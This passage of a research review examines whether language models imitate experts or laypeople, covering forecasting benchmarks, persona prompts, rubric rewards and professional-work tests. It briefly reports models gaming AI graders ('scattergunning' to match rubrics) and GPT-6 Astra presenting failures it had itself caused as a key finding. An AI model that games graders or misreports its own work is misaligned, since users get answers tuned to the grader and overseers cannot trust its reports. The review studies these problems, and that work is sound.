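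At that time the median public forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. GPT-4.5 was then the best model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.131 for GPT-4, from March 2023. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that the gap between the leading models and the superforecasters was down to 0.017 in January 2026.

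The newer results use the Brier Index, which ForecastBench adopted in 2026. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so uninformed guessing scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100.

| Date | Questions | Superforecasters | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Market | 80.3 | 75.8 (best model) |
| July 2026 | All | 69.3 | 67.7 (Foresight-v3, ranked fourth) |
| August 2026 | Market | 75.6 | 76.6 (Cassi) |

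The April figures come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the July figures from Lightning Rod, which built Foresight-v3, and the August figures from Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026). The superforecasters' market score fell by 4.7 points even though their forecasts never changed. Dominus traces the drop to the difficulty adjustment, which rescales everyone's scores when the pool of questions gets harder.

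In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In early results on dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. However, the people and the models have answered different questions, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, says the superforecasters also worked under time pressure and without their usual teams.

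Metaculus contests are fairer because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that general chatbots are about six months behind.

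### Copying the market price

ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets entrants see the market price for each market question, so their scores may partly reflect the traders' skill. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated that submitting the market price as the forecast would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that. Cassi and the superforecasters did better than the price when tested individually, but neither result remains significant after correcting for 527 tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, which is close to the score for always answering 50%. These models had no web search, so their scores don't show how well a modern agent can forecast.

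Like the models, the superforecasters saw the market prices, but they seem to have added more information to them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company's analysis of 25 ForecastBench rounds, estimates that the models added close to zero information and that larger models did no better. The superforecasters, who took part in only one round, added at least ten times as much as the models.

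### Whether models lean toward media opinion

A direct test of whether language models imitate pundits would compare columnists' predictions with forecasts from models not trained to forecast, and check whether both were wrong in the same direction. Researchers don't seem to have done this. The nearest evidence is *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions. The pooled forecasts were about as accurate as a human crowd's, but the models' average probability was above 50% even though about half of the events happened.

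Media coverage could cause this bias, since journalists write more about a war that might start than about one that probably won't. Or the models may just tend to answer "yes". Rewording each question so that a "yes" answer means no change could distinguish between these explanations.

Models may also pick up the news indirectly through market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a forecast about the US Federal Reserve in which superforecasters barely changed their estimates in response to prominent news, and were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI tied to market trackers has to change its forecast whenever the market moves. Such an AI would imitate traders' overreaction, whatever it had learned from newspapers in training.

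### Training on questions that have resolved

Developers can also train a model on what happened instead of what people wrote. The model forecasts the same past event several times, and training reinforces the forecasts that scored better than average. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied this approach to 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. The average of seven runs reached a Brier score of 0.190, significantly better than the scores of much larger models.

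Newer work also trains the model to find its own evidence. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (*Do Your Own Research*, 2026) trained a small open model on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They hid the market price and filtered out pages published after each forecast date. On new questions, the trained model scored 0.254, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, and three other frontier models were further behind.

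All of these scores are slightly worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The traders scored 0.189. The test is hard because Afifi and colleagues chose questions that traders considered undecided, but beating the other models on it is only a modest achievement.

Most of the clear improvement was in calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. The average gap fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. The model also went from answering 79% of questions to answering almost all of them, and it searched less. It had learned how much weight to give its evidence, as Goldberg's formula did when it was fitted to the diagnoses.

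Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, found larger gains. They trained a model on 1,028 events, most of which it had to forecast on several dates as more news came out. On questions that often had more than two possible answers, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score, summed over all the answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. Ye and colleagues also swapped the evidence that the original and trained models had found, and showed that the trained model had become better both at finding useful articles and at turning them into probabilities. Better imitation of forecasters' prose can't explain these improvements, because the reward depended on how events turned out and on a valid answer format.

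Outcomes are a noisy training signal, however. In one example from Afifi and colleagues, the model had to predict whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. Its filters blocked several pages, and it reasoned mainly from Trump's first term and the 2024 campaign. It gave a 20% chance, and no meeting took place, so it got an excellent score of 0.04 even though its reasoning had missed almost two years of news.

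*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) argues for training on market prices instead of event outcomes. Estimating a 70% chance to within a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 84 outcomes from similar events, while a good market provides the estimate at once. Levy trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on 512 heavily traded questions, and its forecasts were then closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

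The model is again imitating people, but they are traders with money at stake rather than columnists. Levy scored it against the traders' prices, so the result can't show whether it predicts events better than they do. Levy also found training on outcomes less effective, but those questions came from other platforms and the model had a different source of information. A cleaner experiment used arithmetic problems, with the correct answer serving as a probability and a simulated coin flip as the outcome. One run learned almost as well from coin flips as from the answers, and another learned little.

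Training a model on market prices passes on the market's biases, which training on outcomes could in principle correct. So far, access to the price has improved forecasts more than training on outcomes has. When Afifi and colleagues withheld the price, the frontier models' Brier scores worsened by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest improvement they had measured from training.

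## Asking the model to answer as an expert

Few users can retrain a model on outcomes or market prices, but anyone can write an expert persona prompt such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". If a model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, the prompt might lead it to imitate the practitioners. In the mixture formula, the prompt would shift weight to practitioners, as register does.

### Why a persona might work

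According to Andreas, a language model can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote the text so far and use them to shape what it writes next. He cites an experiment from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, in which the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them. Truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience reduced them to less than 20%. The Professor Smith prompt also contained truthful answers to unrelated questions, which may explain some or all of the increase.

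*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* tested how a model could carry truthfulness over from one subject to another. The researchers trained a small model on equations with invented operators, each of which had a true meaning and a false one. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. Each equation began with a label for its author. When the data included a group of authors who were truthful about every operator, the model could see a similar author's equations for three operators and predict truthful results from that author for a fourth. This stopped working when different authors were truthful about different operators, because the truthful equations no longer came from one kind of author.

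Probes recovered both the true and the false answer from the model's internal state with 79% to 100% accuracy, whichever author was writing. Probes for an unrelated operator's answer reached at most 48%. The model apparently computed both answers and used the author's identity to choose between them. If large models treat medicine the same way, a persona could bring out a practitioner's answer that the model already contains. But this requires practitioners to write like each other and differently from everyone else.

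Marks and colleagues think post-training has already settled much of this choice. They cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that models internally represent the Assistant as close to helpful, professional kinds of people. Marks and colleagues also point out that a character's mistakes can come from the author's own ignorance. If an author thinks water boils at 50°C, calling the character a chemist won't correct the error.

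### Early models and buggy code

Some of the first evidence that context changes the quality of a model's work came from programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 158 programming problems. Each problem came after three solved examples. In one condition the examples were correct, and in another they contained subtle bugs, such as counting one item too few.

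Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. The mixture formula predicts both the drop and its growth with model size, since a programmer who has made three mistakes will probably make another, and a better predictor detects those mistakes more reliably.

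A more dramatic result comes from *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), in which models had to finish a half-written function. On one benchmark, they succeeded 41% to 55% of the time when the existing half was sound, and 0.5% to 3% when it contained a potential bug. Here the bug was in the function itself, so the models had to work around it. They often wrote the same continuation as they did for the sound version, which suggests that they missed the bug rather than imitated a bad programmer.

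Training a model on more right answers than wrong ones doesn't guarantee that it will give the right one either. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models tended to reproduce known bugs rather than the fixes, although their training data contained more of the fixes. One suggested reason is that the bugs resemble mistakes programmers commonly make.

### Expert personas on factual questions

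*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. Adding a role to the prompt did not improve performance, and the effect of any particular role was largely random.

Later test results conflict on whether expert personas are harmless. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. An expert persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona.

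More specific expert personas did slightly better. Each step in specificity, such as from "expert in history" to "expert in ancient history" or from there to "expert in Minoan civilization", added an average of 0.8 percentage points. Another model had written these personas after reading the question, so they may have worked as hints about the topic. Matching the expert to the field mattered less. Moving from an unrelated expert to a related one, or from a related one to the right one, added 0.2 points.

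Irrelevant details had larger effects. Telling a model its name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That drop is so large partly because Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for the worst of twelve names and six colours, but such details also lowered accuracy significantly on average. If "Your favorite color is green" can change a score, a small gain from one expert persona is weak evidence that the model imitated an expert.

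*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found clearer harm in six models. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model without a persona correctly calculated that two dice have a 35 in 36 chance of totalling at least 3. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

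The same personas improved writing, role-play and the extraction of information from text. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with what models learn in post-training, such as tone and format, but interfere with recalling what models learned in pretraining. Their sorting of tasks looks partly fitted to the results, though, because it counts mathematics and coding, where personas hurt, as pretraining skills, and reasoning and science, where personas helped, as matters of format.

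In two models trained on the output of a reasoning model, every persona improved performance in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task. The gain seems to have come from the longer prompt, since a writing expert has no special insight into physics.

### Depth and clarity

Most people ask chatbots open questions rather than exam questions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,140 open questions. The study compared prompts that gave the model no role, a generic expert role, or a specific role such as cardiologist or corporate lawyer, which a search program and a second model chose from a list of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being told which prompt had produced them.

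| | No role | Generic expert | Chosen role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average, questions asking for advice | 4.38 | 4.39 | 4.40 |
| Average, questions asking for an explanation | 4.44 | 4.33 | 4.32 |

Roles made the answers deeper but less clear, and had almost no effect on accuracy. They slightly improved answers to requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, but worsened explanations, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. In a separate breakdown by field, medicine and psychology answers scored highest with the chosen role (4.46 and 4.45, against 4.39 with no role in both fields), while law, finance, science and technology answers scored highest with no role.

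Xiao and colleagues suspect that the roles help in medicine and psychology because people mostly want advice in those fields, but they don't report separate results for advice and explanations within each field. The gains are also very small, and may come more from how the answers were graded than from their quality. The chosen roles produced longer answers with more caveats and specialist terms, which a language model may grade as depth. No doctors or lawyers checked whether the advice was better.

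### A persona that changes decisions

Medical triage offers a better test of judgment because the answer is a decision. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical models 1,466 real emergency department cases of suspected stroke or a related condition, and 201 routine cases. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The researchers varied only the sentence that told the model who it was.

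A persona can change what a model decides as well as how it writes. Telling the models that they were an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 points on the routine cases.

The medical personas made models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points. If nearly all the suspected stroke patients needed emergency care, this shift alone would raise accuracy on them and lower it on routine cases, even if the models were no better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

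The San Francisco admission records show that emergency physicians send most of their patients home. Triage and admission are different decisions, but a model that treats nearly every case as an emergency sounds more like an emergency doctor on television than one at work. A simpler explanation may be that the word "emergency" in the persona made the answer "emergency care" more likely. Abdullahi and colleagues did not test a family doctor persona. Doing so would help show whether models adopt the habits of the profession they are given.

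Describing an emergency physician as "cautious" or "bold" changed two models' choices only slightly, and in opposite directions. One model chose emergency care in 72% of cases as the cautious physician and 69% as the bold one, while the other chose it in 85% and 87%. The players in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame also behaved much the same whether the prompt called them pacifists or sociopaths.

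Three clinicians also compared answers written with and without medical personas. On questions about patient safety, they preferred the persona's answers in 77.5% of the judgments they made with at least moderate confidence. When they compared the reasoning behind triage decisions, they had low confidence in 96% of their judgments. If experienced physicians can't tell which reasoning is better, a user without medical training is unlikely to notice when a persona has changed only the style.

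### Why judgment may stay the same

An expert persona may have little effect after post-training. In the worked example, a cue that is 20 times more likely in practitioners' writing than in other writing raises the probability of answer B from 36% to 71%. Suppose post-training has already favoured practitioners by a factor of 100, giving them 92% of the weight and B a probability of 85%. The same cue then raises B only to 90%, and near temperature zero it changes nothing.

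The prompt may also lead the model to imitate the wrong writers. Cardiologists rarely begin a case note by saying they are experienced cardiologists. Such sentences are more typical of fiction, advertising and advice on writing prompts, where the expert is an invented character. A model that continues such text well will use technical terms confidently and may offer a dramatic diagnosis. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to be a realist judge, it adopted the language of one but still upheld the conviction.

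The model may lack the practitioner's judgment altogether. If nobody has written down how sick a patient must be before a hospital admits them, asking the model to answer as a doctor can't supply that threshold.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving real cases with recorded decisions to both a base model and the chatbot made from it. Each would answer with no persona, with an expert persona, and with an irrelevant persona of the same length. The researchers would score only the decisions and also ask members of the public what they think an expert would decide.

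| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Post-training already selects the practitioner | The persona moves the base model toward the recorded decisions, and the chatbot is already close to them |
| The persona calls up a portrayal of an expert | Decisions move toward the public's guesses about experts, not toward the records |
| The judgment is missing | No persona brings either model closer to the records, but adding similar past cases to the prompt does |

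The irrelevant persona matters because Luz de Araujo and colleagues showed that a name or a colour can change a model's answers too.

### Writing the question as a practitioner would

A user can write what an expert would write instead of naming an expert. A patient might ask, "I've had chest pain for three days and it's worse on the stairs. Should I be worried?" A physician might describe a 58-year-old smoker with three days of chest pain on exertion that stops with rest, no previous heart disease and a normal ECG. In a model's training text, practitioners' decisions follow descriptions like this far more often than they follow "You are an experienced cardiologist."

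Some evidence suggests that the wording of a question affects whether the answer will be true. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* trained probes on the internal state of Alpaca, an early open chatbot, as it processed TruthfulQA questions. Before Alpaca began its answer, the probes could predict whether it would be truthful, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers think the model detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it. Another possible explanation is that some questions were harder, although the probes beat guessing within all but one of the six largest topics.

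The physician's version also adds facts, which would help any reader. The studies by Xia and by Singh and colleagues held the facts fixed, and they suggest that register itself matters little in strong models. A user of a current model should therefore gain more from adding the patient's age, the timing of the symptoms and the test results than from replacing "stairs" with "exertion".

A patient who imitates a clinical note may report an examination that nobody has carried out. If they write "no neurological deficit", the model may treat this as a real finding. The models that Omar and colleagues tested were much more likely to accept false claims in discharge notes than in forum posts, though the claims also differed.

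### Supplying practitioners' documents

With retrieval, a search program finds documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Practitioners can then shape the answer even if they wrote little of the training text, because a single guideline can be the main text in the prompt. Retrieval may explain much of ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead over GPT-5.4 alone on HealthBench Professional, although the product may differ in other ways.

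When the documents disagree, the model has to choose between them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models paragraphs that supported conflicting answers and measured how often each model gave the answer a paragraph supported. Every model except GPT-4 more often followed paragraphs whose content was more similar to the question. A paragraph's readability and range of vocabulary made no difference. A model that chooses this way will follow a wellness site that repeats the user's question over a clinical guideline that doesn't use the same words.

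Newer models do respond to authority when the prompt names the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) attached sources to conflicting claims and found that models ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. They also preferred claims with a named source to claims without one, and popular sources to less popular ones. This isn't a ranking by expertise, so models would presumably favor a health ministry's press release over a surgeon's personal account of an operation, and might favor a newspaper columnist over a retired diplomat.

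A source's credibility also depends on what it says. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared people's and models' credibility ratings for meaningless spiritual-sounding statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People rated the scientist higher, by 4.34 to 3.69. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format, and tied the two speakers in the rest. When equally meaningless statements used the vocabulary of physics, the models rated the spiritual leader much lower. They seem to have judged whether the words suited the speaker, which is close to judging how probable the text was. If models treat retrieved documents the same way, they may discount a physician's sound advice when it differs from what physicians usually publish.

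When a model searches for sources to answer a health question, the results can include forum threads and video transcripts. People asking about symptoms use everyday words, as do other patients writing about theirs, so a search program that matches similar wording will tend to find text by non-experts. How much this affects the answer depends on whether the model chooses sources by relevance or by name. Writing the question in clinical terms should help even if the model ignores the style of the question, because it changes which documents the search program finds.

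Most of the practitioner documents a search can find are guidelines and articles, which give the profession's official account. GPT-4 would not have learned from them how many patients an emergency department usually sends home. A hospital could supply that information from its own records by adding to the prompt the notes of similar past patients and what its physicians decided. The model would then have examples of the physicians' threshold for sending patients home, along with any mistakes those physicians shared.

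## Training on experts' judgments instead of their published text

Developers can use experts' judgments in post-training by having experts write, compare or grade answers. How much those experts have published then matters less. Post-training also changes the model itself, whereas a hospital that adds its physicians' past decisions to the prompt has to do so again for every patient.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

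The most direct method is to pay experts to write good answers, called demonstrations, and train the model to predict them. This is still imitation learning, but experts write all of the new text. When a developer asks for an ideal answer, an expert may write something different from what they do at work. For example, a physician may write "admit the patient if in doubt" for a training set but send a similar patient home in practice. Demonstrations also don't show which of their parts matter, so the model learns the expert's phrasing along with the diagnosis.

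People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so developers also ask people to compare answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for chatbots such as ChatGPT. People see several answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

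Comparisons reflect the judgment of whoever made them, and they can't correct a mistake the graders miss. They also don't record why one answer was better. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that reward models tend to pick up superficial features, such as an answer's length and formatting.

### Rubrics turned into rewards

With a rubric, experts can state their reasons. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on rubrics in four steps:

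1. For each question, a language model writes a list of criteria, usually based on a reference answer, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge model grades each answer against the criteria.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.

In the simplest version, the reward works like a HealthBench Professional score: the points an answer earns, divided by the points available.

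One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that he needs 780 units (milliequivalents) in total but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric strictly to two invented answers. One shows the calculation and gives him all 780 units in four hours. The other just says, "Give about 150 and test his blood again."

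| Criterion | Points | Full dose, with calculation | Safe dose, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the total with the right formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the steps, then reduces the dose for safety | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 0 |
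| Notes that the values call for cautious treatment | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitfall: leaves out the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 22 | 7 | 4 |

The answer with five times the recommended dose scores 32%, and the safe one scores 18%. (Gunjal and colleagues trained with weights that depend only on the labels, which give 32% and 19%.) Each criterion is sensible, but a physician wouldn't add them up this way, because clear working doesn't make up for an overdose. If the safe answer also explained that rapid correction is dangerous, it would score 41%. A model trained on this rubric would therefore learn to explain itself, which is useful, but a specialist's correct one-line answer would get a low score.

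Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge model read all the criteria and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. A judge that recognizes the overdose can mark the answer down heavily. But the judge model, rather than an expert, then determines how much each criterion counts.

They also compared rubrics with other training methods, using about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing:

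| Training method | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating by a judge model | 23.9% |
| Overall rating by a judge model that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitating experts' answers worked worst, but the comparison favours rubrics because HealthBench itself grades with rubrics. Physicians' own replies also scored low under those rubrics.

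Model-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones when the model had a reference answer to work from. This suggests that experts need to supply the reference answers but not the rubrics. However, stronger language models can also write the reference answers, in which case no expert needs to be involved.

In a separate test, leaving out the pitfalls made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at writing pitfalls because anticipating the mistakes that matter often takes human intuition and experience in the field. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) brings back subject experts to guide the rubrics.

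Models can also learn to satisfy the grader instead of the expert. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional tasks, had to change its judge model because of "scattergunning", which presumably means listing many possible answers so that one might match the rubric (Mercor, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing answers that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

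### Rewards from checkable outcomes

When a question has a known answer, the rubric's only criterion can be whether the model's answer matches it. Developers train models this way on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and train forecasters similarly on events whose outcomes are known. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, so a model can in principle learn that a whole profession was wrong.

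Training a model on outcomes still requires someone to choose the outcome. Suppose a hospital rewards a model for each patient it sends home who doesn't return within three days. The reward would count a patient who went to another hospital as a success, and it couldn't show whether an admitted patient would have been fine at home. A model trained on this reward might match the hospital's records less well than one trained on its physicians' decisions, or it might improve on those decisions, and the hospital couldn't tell which from the reward alone.

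The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a correct final answer doesn't show how good the reasoning was. It describes work that used checkable rewards for questions with known answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either alone.

### When the graders are amateurs

The people hired to judge answers differ in expertise, as do the people who wrote the training text. Suppose specialists make 20% of the comparisons and prefer a short, correct answer to a long, flawed one 90% of the time. Amateurs make the other 80% and prefer the long answer 70% of the time. The long answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. Reinforcement learning favours higher-scoring answers, so the finished chatbot may give the long answer nearly every time, much as lowering the temperature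 makes a model favour its most likely answer.

Amateur graders do the most harm when they can't see how the answers differ. Two translations of a contract may read equally well to someone who doesn't know the original language, even if one mistranslates an obligation as an option. Adding more amateur graders won't help, because they all lack the same information.

A single overall verdict can also hide what an expert noticed. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) notes that image models now produce graphic design on a large scale but still learn mainly from overall verdicts on photo-style images. Zhu and colleagues instead collected professional designers' preferences on several separate qualities.

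Burns and colleagues studied poor supervision with a small language model in the role of the amateur. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which showed how well it could do. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

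$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The student nearly always outperformed its supervisor. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

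Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, although training a series of gradually larger models helped. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task most resembles training on amateurs' comparisons, and no method, including the series of models, came close to closing the gap.

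The student can outperform its supervisor because it already has much of the required ability from pretraining, and the labels mostly show it which task to do. But it also copies the supervisor's mistakes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and when the gap in ability was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse. With unlimited labels, plain imitation would reproduce the supervisor exactly. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, and mistakes that were harder to imitate did less damage.

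Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human supervision could turn out differently from supervision by a small model. The pretraining text already contained human-level answers, which may have made the right answers easy to bring out. The student model may also copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. Both reasons probably apply to a medical chatbot. Its training text includes enough writing by practitioners that an amateur's rough guidance might bring out a practitioner's answer, but also enough lay writing for it to reproduce the amateur's misconceptions fluently.

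Later work has mostly clarified when the method should succeed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount that the two disagree. It also finds that good results require a reasonably accurate, well-calibrated teacher and a student that doesn't train for too long. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes the improvement to the student correcting some wrong labels and extending what it learned to cases the labels didn't cover. A misconception shared by all the amateurs would be hard to correct by either process, because no label contradicts it.

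### The results against professionals' work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether models can produce work as good as a professional's. They recruited experts from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts, with an average of 14 years' experience. The experts turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's without being told which was which.

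GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, and GPT-5's was 39.0%. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. These scores are from 2025. OpenAI's models had been improving at a roughly steady pace, so today's models have probably passed 50%.

Models most often lost to the professionals because they didn't fully follow the instructions, though GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and called its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings. In another 23%, they thought its work was better than the professional's.

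GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, confidential personal information or communication with other people. It also gives the model detailed instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, omitting where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. A high score therefore shows that a model can do professional work once somebody with judgment has defined the task.

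Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to pick fields by their share of the economy. They test models in 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their 206 tasks.

The research group Epoch AI set a stricter test. It gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results as it would an employee's. In an earlier trial, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one researcher picked three tasks, mostly from his own job, and the models failed all of them. By October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the test covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable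 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November six models, some of them new, again failed to reach the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in about a month.

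Epoch's result is compatible with GDPval's because the two tests score work differently. A model can win a GDPval comparison with flawed work if the professional's work is worse, but Epoch's test requires it to meet every criterion. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets 90% of them on average but meets all ten in only 35% of attempts.

Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. Epoch dropped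 basic charts from the test because models could already make them well enough, and it now partly automates that task.

Astra's code for the pilot ran, and its percentages may have been right. Its mistake was not investigating why so many answers were missing, which an experienced researcher would do without a checklist. A developer could add that step to a rubric, but the next experiment would fail in some other way.

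### Choosing between research ideas

Researchers call the ability to make such choices taste. *TastyBench* defines it as the intuitions and good judgment that guide open-ended research decisions with no obvious way to find the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark that shares only its name with the designers' dataset, measures taste in AI safety research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

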